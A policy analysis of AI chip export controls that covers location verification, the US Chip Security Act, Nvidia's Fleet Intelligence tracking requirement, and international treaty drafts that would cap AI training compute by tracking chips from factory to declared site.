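The study concludes that location verification would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Pings also cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

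The second and more serious limitation is that a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad. It gets the use of the chips without smuggling anything, and a location check would show every chip where it should be. If tracking makes smuggling harder, renting becomes more attractive. The Commerce Department has written separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

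### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on location verification is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad within a year of becoming law, so that officials could reliably check for illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify.

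Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman also complains that the 2025 version of the bill had shorter deadlines. The first objection is good, but the Commerce Department could address it by requiring pings or unannounced visits, because the bill lets the department choose the mechanism.

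In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The measures are the Chip Security Act; the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines; and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that attaching the Chip Security Act to a defence bill is inhibiting debate about it.

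On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text was due within days. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, but it had not done so as of early December.

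The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about Foster's account.

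Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But the technical evidence supports Foster. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that developers have already demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100s, and Transformer reports that the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The association has a stronger case when it calls the requirements untested. A demonstration on a few chips provides little evidence about how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce, or how well it would work against a determined smuggler.

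### Nvidia's own tracking software

Three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software, released in 2025, to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved into China in 2024 and 2025. In the announcement, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused.

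Fleet Intelligence relies on remote attestation, which is good evidence that a particular Nvidia chip sent a signed report. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the H100 and H200, although the H100 has attestation hardware too.

An auditor has to take much of the rest on trust. A signed report does not prove that nobody has extracted the chip's key, and Voltgrid News also reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. The customer holds the data, and Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see any of it outside an audit. A company that had resold half its chips could present accurate reports on the other half. To detect this, the auditor would need an independent list of the company's purchases, which CSET wants a central body to keep. Fleet Intelligence reports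 on hardware, so a neocloud could also pass every location check while renting its chips to a customer that the export controls are meant to exclude.

### Dependence on American chip designers

Unlike many other proposals, location verification depends on where the chip designers are based. The US government can require Nvidia and AMD to add the feature because they are American companies, and it could still do so if they moved production from TSMC to another foundry. It cannot require this of Huawei, so the scheme does not cover Huawei's Ascend processors.

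Like the CNAS module, tracking does little harm to export controls while buyers still want American chips. If Huawei's chips became nearly as good and just as easy to get, buyers who disliked tracking could switch, and China would lose less when officials caught a smuggler. Epoch AI expects the gap in performance and volume to last through this decade, which suggests that tracking would be useful for several years. Because it can start with software, it could be running for most of that time.

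The scheme also needs political support in Washington. Winter-Levy, an analyst quoted in Transformer, argues that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that the government's interest in doing so may not last much longer. The measures in the defence bill suggest that Congress, at least, still wants these restrictions.

### The effect on buyers

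Opponents of tracking argue that it will drive foreign buyers away. Their best-known example is China's reaction to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits on China. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

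The episode shows that even a proposal for tracking can cause trouble for Nvidia in China. It is weaker evidence about what customers want, because the complaint came from a government that was also trying to build up its own chip industry. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports had left about 600,000 of those chips in Hong Kong by November 2026. Several large Chinese internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 each. The smuggling also suggests that Chinese demand for American chips is strong.

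This argument mainly concerns buyers who can already buy American chips legally, in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. A location check should worry them less than an operating licence, because it cannot switch chips off. They might still fear that it is a first step towards a control that can. IAPS suggests that regulators could one day disable or slow down chips whose location they could not verify, although the Chip Security Act does not require this.

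Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that tracking will keep these buyers, because BIS could then fight smuggling without broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips. O'Gara and colleagues make the same case for on-chip mechanisms in general, and add that tracking could reduce paperwork for honest owners by giving them an easy way to prove that they had not passed their chips on. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes the same trade of security features for market access as CNAS, but only in allied and neutral countries, not in China or Russia. BIS has already tried a version of this by making one type of export authorisation conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips have stayed in the intended country, and it named delay-based checks as an acceptable method.

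More recently, however, Washington has mostly added controls instead of relaxing them in return for tracking. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that AI chip sales to five more countries would need a licence (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Two weeks later Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds. A neocloud in one of those five countries would have to both run the tracking software and wait for a licence, so it has little reason to think it is accepting tracking in exchange for easier access.

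## Treaties that limit AI training by tracking chips

Operating licences and location checks would mostly bind the foreign customers of American chip companies. A treaty could also bind American AI developers, which matters to researchers who fear superintelligence no matter who builds it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted such a treaty for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from developing AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The authors say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

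### What the draft would limit

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data to the coalition's technical body, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

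These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by then. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce the limits, the draft requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab.

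The number 16 comes from how long an undeclared cluster would need to break the rules. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in FP8, a fast, low-precision number format. Training rarely reaches peak speed, so the authors assume half of it:

- 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP takes 100 times as long, or about 2 years

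Sixteen hidden H100s could therefore reach the monitored range in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned one. Larger hidden clusters are much more dangerous because, at the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in just over a day.

### Monitoring chip factories

Under Article VI of the draft, the technical body would record new AI chips at the factory and track them until they were installed at a declared site. It would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

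Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the supply chain is "narrow and specialized". They point to ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, and add that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. An online version of the draft, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument and calls the chain "hard to clandestinely replicate".

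That description leaves out SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors with DUV machines. The authors suggest tracking EUV machines as a first step, but this would reveal nothing about SMIC's output. Inspectors would have to count chips inside SMIC's factories, which the draft would allow because China would be a member. Chinese production is therefore a smaller problem for this treaty than for a rule that only the United States and its allies enforce. But the inspectors would depend on China's cooperation. A short-notice "challenge inspection" needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious.

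The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, but each equipment sale would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can make them for much longer. The concern is that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Read literally, the rule would let China veto the delivery of an ASML machine to Arizona and let the United States veto one to Shanghai. The council could also cap annual chip production so that no member could stockpile chips for a race after leaving.

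If inspectors cannot track what a factory makes, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they can. If monitoring and the fight against smuggling failed more widely, the authors suggest that the coalition could ban all production of new AI chips. The coalition would then lose the benefits of new chips for permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to check that factories had closed or switched to other products. Both fallbacks require the coalition to have authority over the factory. If the factory were in a country outside the agreement, the coalition would have to deny it equipment, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes, which the draft explicitly allows.

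The draft is also meant to preserve the supply chain concentration it relies on. Article VIII restricts research into better chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips, partly because monitoring is much easier while chipmaking stays complex and centralised. The restrictions would apply to ASML and TSMC as well as their Chinese rivals, but ASML and TSMC are many years ahead. China would therefore be agreeing to stay behind after its leaders have spent two decades trying to catch up.

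### Taiwan's place in a treaty

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, so Taiwan could hardly sign a China-led treaty as an equal member. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could likewise declare that it would follow the AI agreement and admit inspectors to its chip factories.

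This solves the legal problem better than the political one. China is not part of the three-way nuclear agreement, but it would help run the AI coalition. The draft obliges the technical body to give all its monitoring data to both the United States and China, so China would receive detailed information about Taiwan's most valuable industry. China could also veto new equipment for TSMC. Taiwan would probably want limits on what inspectors could pass on, but those limits would make China less sure that nobody was diverting chips.

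### Who would be denied chips

If China joined the agreement, the coalition would need to count the chips made in Chinese factories but would not need to block the factories' access to chipmaking equipment. Blocking access would matter mainly for countries that stayed outside the agreement and for members that left.

Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-member countries. Members would need permission to sell them even ordinary chips at 28 nm or more advanced, which include the main processor of any modern smartphone. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, although the authors would consider ending this too. The authors see these rules as a reason to join, since members could make and own AI chips under supervision.

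A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its declared clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, as North Korea showed when it left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If China left in 2028 and kept its factories, it would still need ASML's help to expand them quickly. By the late 2030s, on most forecasts, it could use its own DUV machines instead. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger safeguards, such as "killswitches" that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but these need the secure hardware that CNAS expected to take years to develop.

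### Finding chips that companies have already sold

Factory monitoring cannot account for chips that left the factory before the treaty. Scher and colleagues would find these chips through compulsory reporting, sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and whistleblowers. Treaty members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues expect to monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the smallest covered clusters to take up to two years, although the treaty text gives members only 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters.

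Sales records are useful because a few companies sold most of the chips. If the supply chain later became less concentrated, the old records would still exist, but they contain little information about chips that smugglers or resellers have since moved.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, examines how well such methods work. It covers three tasks: monitoring chips at known sites, keeping new chips from reaching hidden sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first task technically feasible because inspectors can cut the power to a known site, and the second because only a handful of factories could supply a hidden one. They expect chip production to remain concentrated in the coming years.

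Finding hidden chips is harder, especially in small clusters. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

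Paper records can reduce the number of untraced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a government actively concealed it.

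The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters. But it is more than 600 times MIRI's limit of 16, and a hidden cluster well below 10,000 could complete a banned training run in days. For clusters between those two sizes, inspectors would depend heavily on records and informants, which are more likely to expose a company than a secret government project. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which the MIRI draft depends on.

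### Two other proposals

Belfield, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, would instead use the same supply chain to enforce international standards for AI regulation. Under the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country whose regulation did not meet those standards. Large training runs could continue under supervision, and Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the largest models in a joint project.

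*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button" that would stop training above a set limit. The proposal is closer to MIRI's draft and takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI research. The team included a member of the campaign group PauseAI, and Koopmanschap later co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*.

| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Pause Button |
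|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Extra scrutiny for the largest runs | Pause above a limit, perhaps 10^25 FLOP at first |
| China | Joint leader | Probably outside | Not among the producers named as examples |
| Counting | Every AI chip from factory to declared site | Chip registry, then audits | Registry of chips, plus tracking of tools and materials |
| Denial | Countries outside or leaving | Countries without approved AI rules | Countries and firms that break the rules |
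| If training needs less computing | Restrict research | The case for the plan weakens | Lower the limit |

Belfield's proposal depends most on the threat of denying countries new chips, which would make them comply because old chips soon become uncompetitive. Its registry could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, where each of the dual-use goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the agreement would probably exclude China, so the registry wouldn't count Chinese factories and the rules wouldn't bind them. If Huawei could export enough good chips, countries that disliked the agreement could buy from it instead.

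The Pause Button requires both tracking chip production and cutting off supplies to violators. Al Ramiah and colleagues would track EUV machines, chip design software, light-sensitive chemicals and packaging tools, and then set national production quotas, modeled partly on American limits on the manufacture of controlled drugs. A violator could lose access to ASML's machines or to design software. This would hurt TSMC severely, but it would do much less harm to a Chinese foundry that already works without EUV machines and may one day have domestic DUV machines.

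### When training needs less computing

All three proposals use computing power as a proxy for what an AI model can do, and the proxy gets worse as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, if the limit stayed fixed, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would in three years achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. That is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

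The coalition could lower its limits, but it would then have to find smaller clusters. Sixteen hidden H100s now need two years to match a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If better algorithms reduced the computing needed about 27-fold, the same chips would need only 27 days. To restore the two-year margin, the coalition would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6, which would require even a single chip to be at a declared site. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold on its own.

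The authors propose restricting research as well as training. Treaty members would have to control or ban work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on kinds of AI that might need few chips. The authors estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors admit that a few people with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

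Al Ramiah and colleagues propose instead that experts revise the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing. This avoids a ban on research but makes the search for hidden chips harder every year. They also cite work by Google DeepMind that cut the network bandwidth needed for distributed training about a hundredfold. The lower bandwidth requirement makes it easier to combine small clusters and weakens rules that restrict the connections between chips.

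If MIRI's research restrictions worked, they would keep the chip limits useful for longer. But the draft agreement lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 its authors did not think those models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that AI that could automate its own development would require more intrusive controls on use. Models have become much more capable since then, so an agreement signed now would probably need some of those controls from the start.

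### Would governments agree?

The most obvious objection is that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. But they argued that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. MIRI adds that policies often lack support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion makes them possible.

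They also propose starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. The two countries would then warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits on training while testing ways to verify them, and finally turn these commitments into the full agreement. The early steps would be useful even without the treaty, because a government that knows where its chips are can enforce many other rules.

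But gradual progress takes time, and the authors themselves argue that delay makes verification harder. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been more than tripling each year, so a delay would leave many more chips to find. American policy is also moving away from such a treaty. The chip measures in the defence bill aim to keep chips from China, whereas the MIRI draft would give China a veto over chipmaking equipment.

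Belfield's agreement is easier to imagine in Washington because it builds on export controls that both American parties support. But it would leave out China, the main rival developer of advanced AI. That may be acceptable to someone who wants AI developed mainly by the United States and its allies. MIRI's authors believe superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether China or the United States built it, so for them, leaving China out would defeat the purpose of an agreement.
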